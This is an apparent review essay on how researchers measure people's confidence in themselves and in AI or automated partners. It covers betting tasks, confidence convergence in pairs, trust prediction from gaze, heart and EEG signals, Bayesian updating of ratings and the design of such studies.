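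The other difficulty is that any bet also depends on the player's appetite for risk. Two players who are equally sure of their aim may choose different stakes because one of them hates to miss. At the highest coherence, 24 of the 38 players hit fewer targets than the trend would suggest, and Schneider and colleagues take this as a sign of overconfident or risk-seeking play. Only overconfidence necessarily means that a player misjudged their aim. Choosing a narrow arc may not even have been a mistake, because it earns more from each hit, which can make up for a few extra misses. The researchers didn't measure appetite for risk separately, which they could have done by asking the same people to bet on gambles with known odds.

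### Two cursors on one screen

The researchers then put people in 50 pairs. The partners sat in separate booths and watched the same dots. Each could see both cursors, so they knew where their partner was pointing and how much their partner was staking. Each player earned their own score. Nobody asked them to cooperate or compete, and they were free to ignore each other.

Most didn't. Of the 34 people who played in pairs, 32 staked detectably more or less than when alone, and more of them raised their stakes than lowered them. Average accuracy did not improve. This sounds like overconfidence, but the average score rose slightly, from 0.236 to 0.247. If people aimed no better, bet more and earned more, they had probably been betting too little on their own. (Scores also rose with practice, and the order of sessions depended largely on when people were available, so practice may explain some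 of this small gain.)

The partners' confidence also converged. In 38 of the 50 pairs (76%), the two players' stakes were closer than when the same two people played alone. Their accuracy was closer in 32 pairs (64%). The less confident player typically gained a lot of confidence, while the more confident one lost very little. In contrast, the more accurate player got worse and the less accurate one hardly improved.

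Partners' confidence would tend to converge even if they took no notice of each other, because a player who was unusually timid in one session will probably be bolder in the next, and an unusually bold one more timid. But this drift towards the average would not make people resemble their particular partner. The correlation between partners' confidence rose from 0.11 when they played alone to 0.54 when they played together. For accuracy, the correlation when they played together was only 0.21, which could easily be chance. The evidence is therefore fairly good that confidence converges and much weaker that accuracy does, although some people played in several pairs, so the 50 pairs aren't independent tests.

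Earlier studies had found that a partner affects people's bets. In *The Perceptual and Social Components of Metacognition* (Pescetelli, Rees and Bahrami, 2016), pairs made visual judgements separately and then together, sharing their wagers. Their stakes depended on both what they had seen and whether they agreed. Schneider and colleagues describe a later study in which Pescetelli and Yeung made the exchange continuous, comparing a fixed report from the partner with confidence reports that both people could watch changing. With the changing reports, confidence rose more when the partners agreed and fell less when they disagreed. This might help explain why the joystick players became more confident on average, though earlier studies of pairs had not reported an overall rise.

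Pescetelli and Yeung (2022), in *Benefits of spontaneous confidence alignment between dyad members*, also found that partners' average confidence converges without their being asked to align it, and that this affects how accurate they are after exchanging opinions. Their explanation is that people differ in how confident they habitually sound. If one person says 70 where another would say 90, neither can tell whose answer is more likely to be right. Once they use the scale the same way, the remaining differences better reflect the evidence each has seen.

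Whether convergence helps seems to depend on the task. In a University of Sydney thesis, *Metacognitive Confidence and Communication in Dyadic Decision-Making*, partners' confidence became more alike under both passive and active communication, but this predicted better accuracy only under passive communication. The joystick players couldn't talk to each other either, and their accuracy didn't improve. Schneider and colleagues suspect that people in some of the earlier experiments benefited from making a joint decision or from having time to reflect on their first answer. A reviewer of *Confidence over competence* suggested that people may treat a partner as their equal regardless of who is better at the task, which would explain why the better player got worse.

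Convergence also complicates measurement, because people may change the confidence they show without changing the confidence they feel. Friedemann, Bang and Yeung (2025), in *Normative and Informational Confidence Matching*, tried to separate the two. Their participants, 29 in one experiment and 59 in another, judged dots or colours and saw the answers and confidence of two partners. The partners were presented as earlier participants but were computer-generated, one underconfident and the other overconfident. On a third of the trials, participants saw no partner's answer and could ask for another, easier look before making a final choice. The researchers took a request as a sign of lower private confidence, since people who are sure have little reason to look again.

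In one version of the task, people received no feedback. They matched their partner's confidence, and how often they asked for another look changed accordingly, so how sure they felt seems to have changed too. In the other version, they learned the right answer every time, and whichever partner reported more confidence decided for both. People again matched their partner's confidence, but they asked for another look as often as before. They had apparently adjusted only what they reported, perhaps so that neither partner would always get their way.

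The joystick game had feedback but no joint decision, so it matches neither version. But players risk losing money if they raise or lower their stake just to fit in, which should discourage them from doing so.

Pressure on confidence may also change how it develops over time. *Forcing confidence* (Gheondea-Eladi and Gheondea, 2026) models the confidence of people in a small group that has to reach a consensus. In the model, adding an outside influence on members' confidence makes it fluctuate more before settling at a lower level.

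### An accurate partner with middling confidence

In human pairs, the more confident player was usually also the more accurate one, so it is hard to tell whether their partner was responding to confidence or accuracy. Schneider and colleagues separated the two by using a computer partner. It pointed in the correct direction, with a little random error and a human-like delay, however unclear the dots were. Its tilt stayed around 0.5, so it gave no clue to when the computer was right. An experimenter pretended to be the person playing.

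Of 33 people, 21 were more accurate than when playing in human pairs, and only 3 were less accurate. At 0% coherence, where the dots showed no direction, 18 of the 33 improved, almost certainly by using the partner's cursor. Earlier targets could also reveal the direction, but human pairs had those too. Evidently, people can notice that a partner is good even when the partner doesn't show sensible confidence.

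Yet 64% of the players showed less confidence than in human pairs, and only 18% showed more. The drop was especially large at 98% coherence, where the direction was obvious and a high stake would have paid well. People seem to have moved towards both the cursor's accurate direction and its middling stake. Part of the drop may be due to people betting more than usual in human pairs. Something similar happened in *Interpersonal alignment of neural evidence accumulation to social exchange of confidence* (2023), which used separate trials. In that study, 12 people and then another 15 judged moving dots alone and later with a partner they believed was in a neighbouring room. Schneider and colleagues cite it as showing that an accurate but unconfident simulated partner makes people's own reports more cautious.

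This result weakens the argument for attaching a financial penalty to confidence reports. The players had become more accurate and could have earned more by betting more, but most of them bet less. Either they felt less sure, or they were copying their partner's stake. The penalty gives people a reason to keep adjusting their stake, but doesn't guarantee that the stake reflects their chance of being right.

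For research on AI, the biggest limitation is that tilt records only self-confidence. When a player follows the partner's cursor, the tilt shows how sure they are of an answer that is partly the partner's. It doesn't show how likely they think the partner is to be right, so researchers can't compare the two or calculate a confidence gap.

The disguise also matters because people may respond differently to a partner they know is a computer. In *Reciprocity of social influence* (2018), participants estimated where a target had appeared and then saw a partner's estimate. They took more advice from a partner who took more of theirs, but not when they believed the partner was a computer. In *Dynamic modulation of social influence by indirect reciprocity* (2021), how reliable people found their partner predicted how far they followed it when they knew it was an algorithm, but not when they thought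 it was human. Joystick players may therefore converge partly out of a courtesy that people extend only to other people. Li and colleagues used an income-prediction system to study how people match the confidence an AI displays, and this matching may not work in the same way.

### Believing that the partner is a machine

Sanchez, Tomei and colleagues (2024), in *What the eyes, confidence, and partner's identity can tell*, varied only what people believed about their partner. On each trial, 14 participants saw two clouds of moving dots and chose the one whose motion was closer to vertical. They said whether they were sure or not sure, saw the partner's answer and then kept or changed their own. The partner was supposedly another participant in half of the 576 trials and a machine-learning algorithm that could also be wrong in the other half. Both partners were fictitious and equally accurate,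 with 80% correct on hard trials, 90% on intermediate ones and 100% on easy ones.

People were sure of their first answer on 63% of trials with the "human" and 59% with the "machine", although their first answers were about equally accurate. The difference was much bigger in their final answers. When the partner disagreed, they switched 35% of the time with the human and 54% with the machine.

The researchers suggest that people assumed the machine would be better at the task. Dolan (2025), in *Believing you're working with a machine lowers your confidence*, quotes Sanchez as speculating that people lowered their own confidence strategically, to rely on the machine more. That seems unnecessary, since they could switch regardless of the confidence they had reported. They may have judged themselves more harshly beside a partner they expected to be better. Other studies have found that people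 distrust machines, and this study had only 14 participants, too few to establish which reaction is more common.

Self-confidence still strongly influenced whether people switched. The table shows how often they switched when the partner disagreed, averaged over both kinds of partner. There were only two possible answers, so in each disagreement either the person or the partner was wrong.

| First answer | Switched when sure | Switched when not sure |
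|---|---|---|
| Right (partner wrong) | 15% | 61% |
| Wrong (partner right) | 23% | 65% |

Whether people changed their answer depended far more on how sure they were than on whether they were right. Those who were unsure over-relied on the partner, giving up a right answer almost as readily as a wrong one. Those who were sure under-relied on it and kept 77% of their mistakes, even though the partner had the right answer.

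On balance, participants should have switched to their partner's answer more often. Both partners were right on 90% of trials overall, so participants would have scored 90% by copying every answer, but they scored 87% with the machine and 82% with the human. Their preference for the machine helped them in this experiment, but only because the researchers had made the partners more accurate than the participants.

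Sanchez and colleagues conclude that the partner's identity affected switching mostly directly, and only slightly through self-confidence. Believing the partner was a machine lowered the share of confident answers by 4 points but raised switching by 19. A joystick that recorded people's stakes on their own answers might have picked up the drop in confidence, but it would have left most of the rise in switching unexplained. To explain that, researchers would need people to also bet on whether the partner is right.

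## Estimating confidence from behaviour and body signals

A bet on whether the partner is right would give people one more thing to report while they work. Some researchers instead try to estimate confidence without asking, using ordinary behaviour, such as mouse movements and gaze, or signals from heart, skin or brain sensors. This is still a minority approach. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* reviewed 33 studies and found that 24 relied mainly on self-report.

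### The case for not asking

*Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures* (Rindfuss, Leary and colleagues, 2025) points out that asking operators for a rating either takes up some of their attention or stops their work, which is hardly acceptable when they are supervising a space mission or a rescue. Less frequent ratings can't capture reactions to single mistakes, whereas a heart monitor records continuously and requires no action from the operator.

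People may also be unable to report what they act on. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who scored higher on a questionnaire about trusting and relying on an AI tended to follow its advice more. But the correlation was only 0.425, so the questionnaire accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour.

*Human-AI Teaming Under Deception* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2025) had people look for targets from a drone in virtual reality, while an AI coloured a marker on each object to show whether it was a target. People rated their confidence after each answer. In poor light, when the AI was wrong, these ratings correlated only weakly with accuracy (0.158). The researchers then combined people's answers into simulated eight-person teams, whose majority vote was right 42.6% of the time. They also used a program to predict answers from the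 same people's brain activity before they responded. Combined in a similar way, these predictions were right 68.3% of the time.

That is a good argument for recording brain activity if the aim is to find targets, but a weaker one against ratings. Someone who reports being 90% sure because the AI has fooled them has still reported their confidence correctly. We would also expect a modest correlation between trust and behaviour if reliance depends on self-confidence as well. The stronger argument against ratings is that questions interrupt people.

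### Training a model to predict ratings

Researchers need labelled examples to estimate confidence from signals such as heartbeat, because these signals don't measure it directly. They record the signals while people work, and interrupt now and then to ask people to rate their confidence. Each rating labels the stretch of signal just before it. The researchers reduce each stretch to a list of numbers, such as average heart rate or, for drivers, the number of glances at the road, and train a model to predict the rating from them. Then they test the model on data they didn't use for training.

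Test results depend heavily on which data researchers hold back for testing. Suppose Anna's heart beats 60 times a minute and she rates her trust at around 80 all day, while Ben's beats 85 times a minute and he rates his at around 30. A model trained on half of each person's ratings can predict the other half very well by learning that a slower heart rate means higher trust. But it has only learned to tell Anna from Ben, and will be useless for a third person. Testing it on people who weren't in the training data would reveal this problem, and a working product would have to handle such people every day.

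Rindfuss and colleagues had 12 people supervise simulated software that searched satellite data for troop movements. The task paused every 45 seconds for a trust rating, which produced 2,304 ratings over four days. The team's model for predicting these ratings could use brain, heart, breathing, skin, gaze and button-click data, as well as questionnaires about each person. It accounted for 64% of the variation in ratings from trials left out of its training data. However, the training data included five other trials with the same person, day and software for each trial left out.

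The researchers corrected the body signals for each person's usual or resting level, which removes clues like Anna's slow heart rate. But with only 12 participants, some of whom gave consistently high or low ratings, the questionnaire answers could still identify people. One possible input was itself a participant's rating of how much they had relied on the software. Rindfuss and colleagues acknowledge that the model still needs testing on new participants.

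Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information*, did run that test. Forty people each read 12 health texts written by an AI or by health professionals, with labels that were sometimes false, and rated their trust in each text. The researchers trained their models on everyone but one person and predicted that person's ratings, repeating this for all 40. The best model sorted ratings into high and low trust with 73% accuracy from gaze alone. Adding heart, skin and temperature data didn't improve accuracy, and none of those signals correlated with trust. The gaze data also covered the rating questions beside the text, which people looked over more when they trusted the text less, so that clue wouldn't be available if nobody asked for ratings.

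Liu, Akash and colleagues (2021) explain in *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction* that new people's trust is hard to predict because one model for everybody ignores individual differences, while a personal model needs a lot of data from each new user. As a compromise, they used ratings of a simulated self-driving car to sort people into a "confident" and a "skeptical" group, and fitted a model to each. These two models predicted trust better than a single general one, but a new user would presumably still have to give a few ratings to show which group they belong to.

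### Mouse movements

A mouse is the cheapest sensor, since most people who work with an AI on a computer already have one. *Assessing the relationship between subjective trust, confidence measurements, and mouse trajectory characteristics* (Dechant, Poeller and colleagues, 2023) asked 146 people to decide whether tweets were offensive, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 60% or 90% of the time. In each of 40 trials, people moved the mouse to one of two buttons, then rated their trust in the AI and their confidence in their decision before learning the right answer.

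People with lower self-confidence took longer to start moving the mouse. The delay was 0.118 standard deviations longer for each standard deviation decrease in self-confidence. Trust in the AI did not detectably predict the delay. People reached a higher top mouse speed when they trusted the AI more, but self-confidence made no detectable difference to top speed.

Two measures like these could in principle distinguish people's confidence in themselves from their confidence in the AI, but the effects are tiny. Even with age, gender and the AI's accuracy included, the model explained only 1.6% of the variation in the delay and 0.8% of the variation in top speed. Knowing how long someone hesitated would shrink the typical error in guessing their self-confidence by less than 1%. People also rated their confidence after seeing the AI's suggestion, so someone may have felt sure partly because the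 AI agreed with them.

A pause can also mean different things depending on when it occurs. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), people used a slider to state a belief and could revise it after seeing an AI's recommendation. Those who took longer after the advice changed their beliefs more, but the time they took before the advice did not predict the size of the change. The paper warns against a causal reading because the time after advice depends partly on whether and how far people decide to move the slider.

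### Heart, skin and gaze at the wheel

*Real-time Trust Prediction in Conditionally Automated Driving Using Physiological Measures* (Ayoub, Avetisian and colleagues, 2022) reports a much better result, an F1 score of 89.1%. Students sat at a desktop driving simulator and played Tetris while the car drove itself. Every 25 seconds, they rated their trust in the car from 0 to 10. The car should have asked them eight times to take over. It did so for a control group, while a second group also got false alarms and a third group got no request for half the hazards.

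The researchers analysed data from 59 people but trained the model on only 37, those in the control group and the group with missed hazards, because false alarms hadn't lowered trust. They labelled ratings of 5 or more "trust" (1,745 ratings) and lower ones "distrust" (484). They split the data into ten parts and tested the model on each part after training it on the other nine. They don't describe keeping each driver's ratings in the same part, so the same driver probably appeared in both training and test data.

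F1 combines two measures. Precision is the share of the model's "trust" predictions that are right, and recall is the share of actual "trust" ratings that it finds. The formula is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Because most ratings were "trust", a program that always output "trust" without using the sensor data would also score well. The table compares this program with the model. The second column and the last row are calculated from the published counts and percentages.

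| Measure | Trained model | Always answering "trust" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 81.6% | 78.3% |
| Precision | 83.4% | 78.3% |
| Recall | 95.5% | 100% |
| F1 | 89.1% | 87.8% |
| Distrust ratings recognised | about 31% | 0% |

The sensors therefore added little more than one point to the headline score. The model also missed more than two-thirds of the distrust ratings, the ones a carmaker would most want to catch. But when the researchers used equal numbers of trust and distrust ratings, its accuracy was 74.8%, compared with 50% for guessing, and its F1 was 75.9%.

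The model may have learned patterns that had little to do with trust. Higher skin conductance, a sign of arousal, went with higher trust, although an earlier study had found lower skin conductance when trust was high and mental load low. Ayoub and colleagues suggest that drivers in the control group may have been enjoying Tetris more. If so, the sensors partly measured enjoyment of the game, and would give different readings for a driver who was bored or asleep.

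### Brain signals and the timing of advice

Electroencephalography (EEG) records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp many times a second, so it could in theory catch changes that a rating every 25 seconds would miss. *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026) used EEG in a version of the drone search with 17 people. The AI either coloured the marker at once and was right 78% of the time, or took 0.9 to 1.6 seconds longer and was right 90% of the time. When the AI was wrong, people were right on 50.2% of trials with the fast AI and 61.1% with the slow one.

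The researchers conclude that instant advice causes "blind compliance", while delayed advice lets people form their own view first and then causes conflict. This is plausible, but the slow AI was also more accurate, so the experiment can't separate the effects of speed and accuracy. Some people may also have answered before the slow advice appeared. The brain recordings don't resolve this, because each covered only the first 0.8 seconds after the marker appeared, which was too early to show any reaction to the slow AI's advice.

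The researchers trained the brain decoder to tell targets from non-targets. Its "confidence" was how clearly a brain signal fell on one side or the other, so it was not a measure of confidence in the ordinary sense either. When the fast AI was wrong, the decoder was right 70.1% of the time. In a computer simulation that combined people who had worked alone into teams of eight, adding the decoder's output raised team accuracy from about 74% to 82%. This is useful for finding targets, but nobody compared the decoder's output with how confident people felt.

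*Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (Cheung, Shih and colleagues, 2025) compared brain signals with trust. Thirty people used three music recommenders that were right about their tastes 20%, 50% or 80% of the time, and they trusted the more accurate ones more. Theta power, the strength of slow brain waves of about 4 to 8 cycles a second, was lowest with the 80% recommender but didn't detectably differ between the other two, although people clearly trusted the 50% recommender more than the 20% one. Researchers generally take theta power over the middle of the forehead as a sign of mental control in many kinds of difficult task, so it may have reflected the effort of dealing with poor recommendations more than trust itself.

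### What the labels pass on

A model trained on people's ratings can't check whether those ratings are accurate. If people understate their trust to seem careful, the model will learn to predict the understated ratings, and a high test score will only show that it predicts them well. The case for not asking people about their confidence is that they report it inaccurately and that asking interrupts them. It is hard to argue both when the model is trained on their ratings, because inaccurate ratings are poor labels. If the ratings are accurate, avoiding the interruption is the only reason left to stop asking.

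Random errors in slider ratings do less harm than consistent bias because they tend to cancel out over thousands of examples. A model trained on these ratings may therefore follow a person's trust more smoothly than the ratings themselves do, but it won't average out errors that always go the same way. Despite the risk of such bias, *Measuring Trust in a Simulated Human Agent Team Task* proposes new behavioural and physiological measures and would check them against self-reports.

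The timing of ratings also affects the labels. *An EEG-network-metric based approach to real-time trust inference in human-autonomy teaming* let participants report their trust whenever they wished and assumed that trust had changed each time they did. But in Dekarske and colleagues' experiment with a simulated robot arm, people who could also choose when to rate mostly waited until they had seen the outcome. Brain activity around a self-timed report could therefore come from seeing a result or deciding to respond, even if trust had not changed.

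A model trained on labels other than ratings avoids these problems, as the target decoder shows, but it doesn't estimate confidence. The obvious alternative label is whether people follow the AI, though that has its own problem.

### Why following advice cannot reveal confidence

Suppose people follow the AI more often the larger their confidence gap is. A simple version of this rule is

chance of following = S(k × (confidence in the AI − self-confidence) + b),

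where S is a curve that rises from 0 to 1, k is how strongly the gap affects the person, and b is their general readiness to follow, which may depend on habit or effort.

If one person gives the AI a 90% chance of being right and themselves 80%, and another gives the AI 60% and themselves 50%, both have a gap of +10 points. With the same k and b, they follow the AI equally often, so observing more choices cannot distinguish the person who is confident in the AI from the one who is unsure of both. Likewise, if someone starts following the AI more, their confidence in it may have risen by 15 points, their self-confidence may have fallen by 15, or b may have changed.

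People's choices do vary with self-confidence. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) looked at 206 trials in which 27 people had first given a different answer from the AI's. They adopted the AI's answer 81.8% of the time when their confidence in their own was at its lowest, and 35.9% of the time when it was at its highest. Someone who saw only the choices could easily have put the whole difference down to trust in the AI. (It was an exploratory analysis, and people may also have thought less of the AI when it contradicted an answer they felt sure of.)

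### Separating the two with more signals

If choices reveal the confidence gap and a second signal reveals self-confidence, adding the two gives confidence in the AI. This works as long as the second signal responds to self-confidence and little else. The delay before the first mouse movement is the right kind of signal, but it accounts for only 1.6% of the variation, which makes it far too weak to use alone on a single decision.

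A more ambitious reply is to model confidence as a hidden state that changes gradually and shows itself only through noisy signals. Qin, Prugsanapan and colleagues (2026), in *An EEG-based non-linear state-space model for trust inference*, did this for trust, with a satellite task like that of Rindfuss and colleagues. For each rating, a neural network squeezes 372 measurements of brain activity into two numbers, aₜ. The model assumes that these reflect a hidden state xₜ, which evolves from one reading to the next:

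xₜ₊₁ = A xₜ + noise
aₜ = C xₜ + noise.

A describes how the state carries over from one time step to the next, and C describes how the state affects the signal. A second network turns the result into a predicted trust rating. Because the state carries over, one odd reading doesn't distort the estimate, and the model can follow a trend.

The model's predictions correlated better with people's ratings than those of a simpler model with a hidden state, although its typical error wasn't detectably smaller. In the test, the model could also use brain activity recorded after each rating, which a live system wouldn't have yet. Each of the ten participants gave a rating every 30 seconds over 16 trials on four days. Each participant also had a personal model, which needed a lot of training data: 12 of those trials, or more than two hours of EEG and about 260 ratings.

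Only further data can show whether a model's two hidden states are confidence in the AI and self-confidence. A model whose states are those two beliefs can make exactly the same predictions as one whose states are their sum and difference, if A and C are adjusted to match. Qin and colleagues collected only trust ratings, so they had no data linking either state to self-confidence.

To separate people's confidence in themselves from their confidence in the AI, including in models that link the two, researchers would need ratings or bets on both from the same people at the same moments. They would also need to change one belief without the other, for example by varying the AI's accuracy while the task stays equally hard, and to vary workload separately so that the model doesn't classify effort as doubt. Then they would need to test the model on new people. Of the experiments with sensors described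 here, only Dechant and colleagues' collected ratings of both beliefs on every trial. Researchers will therefore have to collect about twice as many ratings as most do now before sensors can replace ratings.

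## What a rating trace records, and how to design a study around it

Collecting more ratings only helps if the ratings change when people's beliefs do. Even when people have to rate an AI after every trial, they very often give the same number as before, so their ratings may not reflect changes in their beliefs.

### Ratings that don't move

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 American adults worked with a simulated AI on three kinds of task: checking grammar, planning a day's travel and answering questions about pictures. Each person did ten trials of each kind, in an order that varied from person to person, for 7,200 trials in all. The researchers scripted the AI to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures.

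Before each task, participants rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were in their own ability and how likely the AI was to be right on the next trial. On each trial, they chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer for them. They then saw the AI's answer, the correct answer and their own answer if they had given one, and rated themselves and the AI again. (In a later paper, the researchers describe participants as seeing the AI's answer before they chose. That would matter for studying reliance, but the ratings came after the feedback in both accounts.)

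To judge whether the ratings changed enough, the researchers compared them with a Bayesian benchmark, the change that probability theory prescribes. It treats a person's opening belief p as if it came from S earlier observations of the AI. After c successes and f failures, the belief should be

(S × p + c) / (S + c + f).

With p = 0.6 and S = 10, the person starts as if they had seen the AI succeed 6 times out of 10. One failure makes that 6 out of 11, so the belief should fall to 0.545, while one success would raise it to 7 out of 11, or 0.636. The arithmetic is the same as in Guo and Yang's model of trust, except that successes and failures count equally here.

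How much a belief should change depends on S. With S = 100, the same failure would lower the belief only to 0.594. To estimate S, the researchers asked people before each task what they would believe about the AI if its next answer were correct, and what they would believe if it were incorrect. For a Bayesian, the two answers differ by 1/(S + 1). Someone who says 64 and 55 has an S of about 10, while someone who says 68 and 48 has an S of 4. In 440 of the 720 blocks of ten trials, people's answers were coherent enough to use. The researchers assumed an S of 10 in another 216 blocks and left the rest out of this analysis.

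The benchmark is therefore largely personal, and compares how far people's ratings moved with how far they had said they would. On average, they moved about half as far. The slope relating actual to prescribed changes was 0.494, where 1 would mean full updating and 0 none. A rating that should have dropped from 60 to 54.5 would typically have dropped to about 57.

*The Belief Update Gate* (2026), by the same researchers, reanalyzed the data to count how often the ratings changed. Of the 7,200 changes in belief about the AI, 67.3% were exactly zero, and 76.4% were smaller than five points. Among the ratings that changed, the slope was 0.949.

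### Why the ratings that moved prove little

Biswas and colleagues warn against concluding from these ratings that people learn almost perfectly whenever they update, because the team selected only ratings that had changed. Leaving out the unchanged ratings raises the average change, whatever the reason they stayed the same.

Averaging only over people who changed their rating can overstate how much people learned, as an invented example shows. Suppose that a failure should lower everyone's belief by 5.5 points but actually lowers it by only 2.75, and that people round their ratings to the nearest multiple of five. Someone whose belief falls from 61 to 58.25 reports 60 both times, while someone whose belief falls from 59 to 56.25 reports 60 and then 55. If beliefs start out evenly spread, 55% of people will change their rating, each by 5 points. The average change is 2.75 points over everyone,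 which is half the ideal, but 5 points over those who changed their rating, which is 91% of the ideal, even though everyone's belief moved by only half the ideal amount.

The individual traces don't look Bayesian either. When the researchers fitted 13 models to each of 656 ten-trial traces, exact Bayesian updating was the best model for only 6. It would have left about 5% of ratings unchanged, whereas people left two-thirds unchanged. A model in which the rating never changes was best most often, for 233 traces. These labels are rough because ten trials are too few to tell similar models apart. In simulations, the method correctly identified 60% of traces from the no-change model and did far worse for most of the others.

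The data can't show why a rating stayed the same, but further evidence could narrow it down:

| Possible reason for an unchanged rating | What would point to it |
|---|---|
| The belief did not change | Ratings stay flat even when accurate reports earn money |
| The belief changed too little to seem worth reporting | Small changes appear once accurate reports earn money |
| The person rounds to favourite numbers | Ratings cluster on values such as 50, 75 and 80 |
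| The person is tired or careless | Ratings stop responding late in the session, even to surprising errors |
| The rating is already near the end of the scale | Unchanged ratings are mostly close to 0 or 100 |

Ratings probably didn't stay the same because people had nothing to learn. People whose rating never moved in all 30 trials saw results just as surprising, given their stated beliefs, as everyone else did. At the end of a task, their ratings were about 30 points away from the AI's real accuracy, compared with 21 for the others. Ratings were more likely to move after a surprising result, so people weren't ignoring the question altogether. About 37% of ratings changed in each of the first three trials of a task, and 29% to 33% after that. This drop could be due to boredom, but it could also be due to learning, since each new result should count for less as people learn.

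Reporting habits may also explain some of what looks like memory between tasks. In the original analysis, Biswas and colleagues found that when people's final rating in one task was 10 points higher, their opening rating in the next tended to be 3 points higher, although the AI's accuracy in the two tasks was unrelated. They interpret this as belief carrying over, which is plausible. But people who favor the upper part of a scale will use it in every task, and the researchers' correction for stable differences between people may not have fully removed this effect.

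A trace seems good enough to show which way a group's confidence is moving, and roughly when. It is much weaker evidence about one person on one trial, especially when the rating hasn't moved.

### Whether asking changes the answer

Asking people to rate their confidence may also change it. Most tests of this effect, called reactivity, have used people working alone on perceptual or reasoning tasks, and their results conflict on the direction of the change.

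In *Confidence judgments interfere with perceptual decision making* (Double and Birney, 2024), students briefly saw two squares of dots and said which had more. In some blocks, they clicked "left" or "right". In others, they used four buttons that combined the answer with a confidence rating, from "definitely left" to "definitely right". In one experiment with 40 students, accuracy was 79.2% with the plain buttons and 71.3% with the combined ones. When students gave their answer first and their confidence afterwards, accuracy was 79.8%, so rating afterwards did not detectably reduce accuracy. The joystick task for continuous betting combines the answer with a stake, so it may reduce accuracy too.

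Other experiments found that the wording of a rating affects performance, or that rating improves it. *Do confidence ratings prime confidence?* (Double and Birney, 2019) found that a rating unrelated to how well people were doing changed their performance when it included the word "confident". A real confidence rating had no such effect when it was reworded to avoid the word. In *The Effect of Confidence Rating on a Primary Visual Task* (Bonder and Gopher, 2019), one group rated their confidence during 200 practice trials of spotting a gap in a ring. In 400 later trials without ratings, this group was more accurate than a group that had practised normally and another that had paused after each trial for as long as a rating takes, so the extra time alone doesn't explain the benefit.

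Much less evidence comes from work with an AI. Srinivasan and Thomason (2025), in *Adjust for Trust*, gave people 30 two-choice science questions. On each question, people answered, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence, answered again and learned the correct answer. One group then rated their trust in the AI, and another didn't.

| | Rated trust | Did not rate trust |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 61.9% | 60.2% |
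| Switched to the AI's answer when they disagreed | 48.6% | 49.9% |
| Over-reliance | 34.8% | 37.2% |
| Under-reliance | 40.7% | 42.0% |

These small differences are reassuring but not conclusive. If each group had 30 people, as in the main experiments, there were only about 175 trials per group on which someone could over-rely, so the difference in over-reliance has a margin of error of roughly 10 percentage points either way. The test also covered only a trust question asked after the feedback. Asking people, just before the AI's advice appears, how likely the AI is to be right could have more effect, because it invites them to compare the AI with themselves at the moment they have to choose.

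Repeated questions may affect self-confidence as well. Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths note in *A rational model of sequential self-assessment* that people assess their own ability differently when they do so throughout a task rather than once at the end. The safest precaution is to include a control group that answers no confidence questions, though comparison with that group can reveal only changes in behaviour.

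### Choices to make before the first trial

A person who scores 70% with an AI might have scored 60% or 80% without it, so researchers also need to measure how people perform alone. On each trial, people should answer before seeing the AI's advice, so that researchers can distinguish relying on the AI from already agreeing with it. People should rate their self-confidence after that first answer and before the advice. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* reports a strong link between self-confidence and adopting the AI's answer, which would have been hard to interpret if people had rated themselves after learning that the AI disagreed.

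Asking people for a first answer makes the task less like ordinary use, where the AI's suggestion is often on the screen from the start. It may also change how they respond to advice. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust* (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier experiments with opposite results. Physicians diagnosed more accurately when they committed to a diagnosis before seeing the advice, but veterinary radiologists did better with the advice from the start and rarely revised a first diagnosis.

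In their own experiment, Kim and colleagues had 50 licensed pharmacists check photographs of pills against prescriptions. The pharmacists did 100 trials without AI, 100 with the AI's assessment visible throughout, and 100 in which the AI intervened only if it disagreed with their decision. After every trial with AI, they learned whether they and the AI had been right, then rated their trust from 0 to 100. The AI is normally 98.5% accurate, so the researchers included enough of its real mistakes to lower its accuracy in the study to about 79%.

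Trust ratings changed by about 16 points, up or down, when the AI challenged a decision, and by only about 3 when it silently agreed. This gap combines the effect of interrupting people with the effect of AI errors. By the published counts, 81% of the challenges were wrong, compared with just over 1% of the silent agreements, because the pharmacists rarely made mistakes themselves. It is fairer to compare only trials on which the AI wrongly rejected the right pills. On those trials, trust fell by 18 points when the AI challenged a correct decision and by 16 when its advice had been visible all along. The timing of advice affects which errors people notice and when, so researchers should compare reactions to the same kind of error.

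Biswas and colleagues gave feedback after every trial because, without it, they couldn't have distinguished a reaction to the AI's performance from uncertainty about the task. Computing the Bayesian benchmark also requires knowing what the person has seen. But many users never get such feedback, or get it much later. A study with immediate feedback shows how people learn in good conditions, and a second group with delayed feedback would show how much that learning depends on the feedback being immediate.

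Most experiments that pay for performance reward correct answers. Srinivasan and Thomason, for example, paid ten cents for each correct final decision. These payments reward people for using the advice well but not for keeping their ratings up to date. Comparing paid with unpaid ratings would help explain the zeros.

Changing the AI's accuracy during a study lets researchers see whether the ratings follow it. They shouldn't announce the change, since people might then just report what they were told. They also need a group whose AI doesn't change. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, the reliability of an automated aid changed from block to block, but trust declined in both groups instead of following reliability. If the study had included only a group whose aid became less reliable, the decline would have looked like people learning that the aid had got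 worse. Researchers also need to measure the effect on behaviour separately. *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* added a direct measure of how much people depended on the automation, which performance shows only indirectly.

Both confidence questions should ask about the same thing on the same scale. Biswas and colleagues asked people how confident they were in their ability to complete the task, but how likely the AI was to be right on the next trial. Although both scales ran from 0 to 100, subtracting one answer from the other mixes a general feeling about ability with a probability. Asking "How likely is it that your answer is right?" and "How likely is it that the AI's answer is right?" avoids this problem and the word "confident". An empty box is probably better than a slider that starts at the previous rating, because leaving the slider alone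 takes the least effort.

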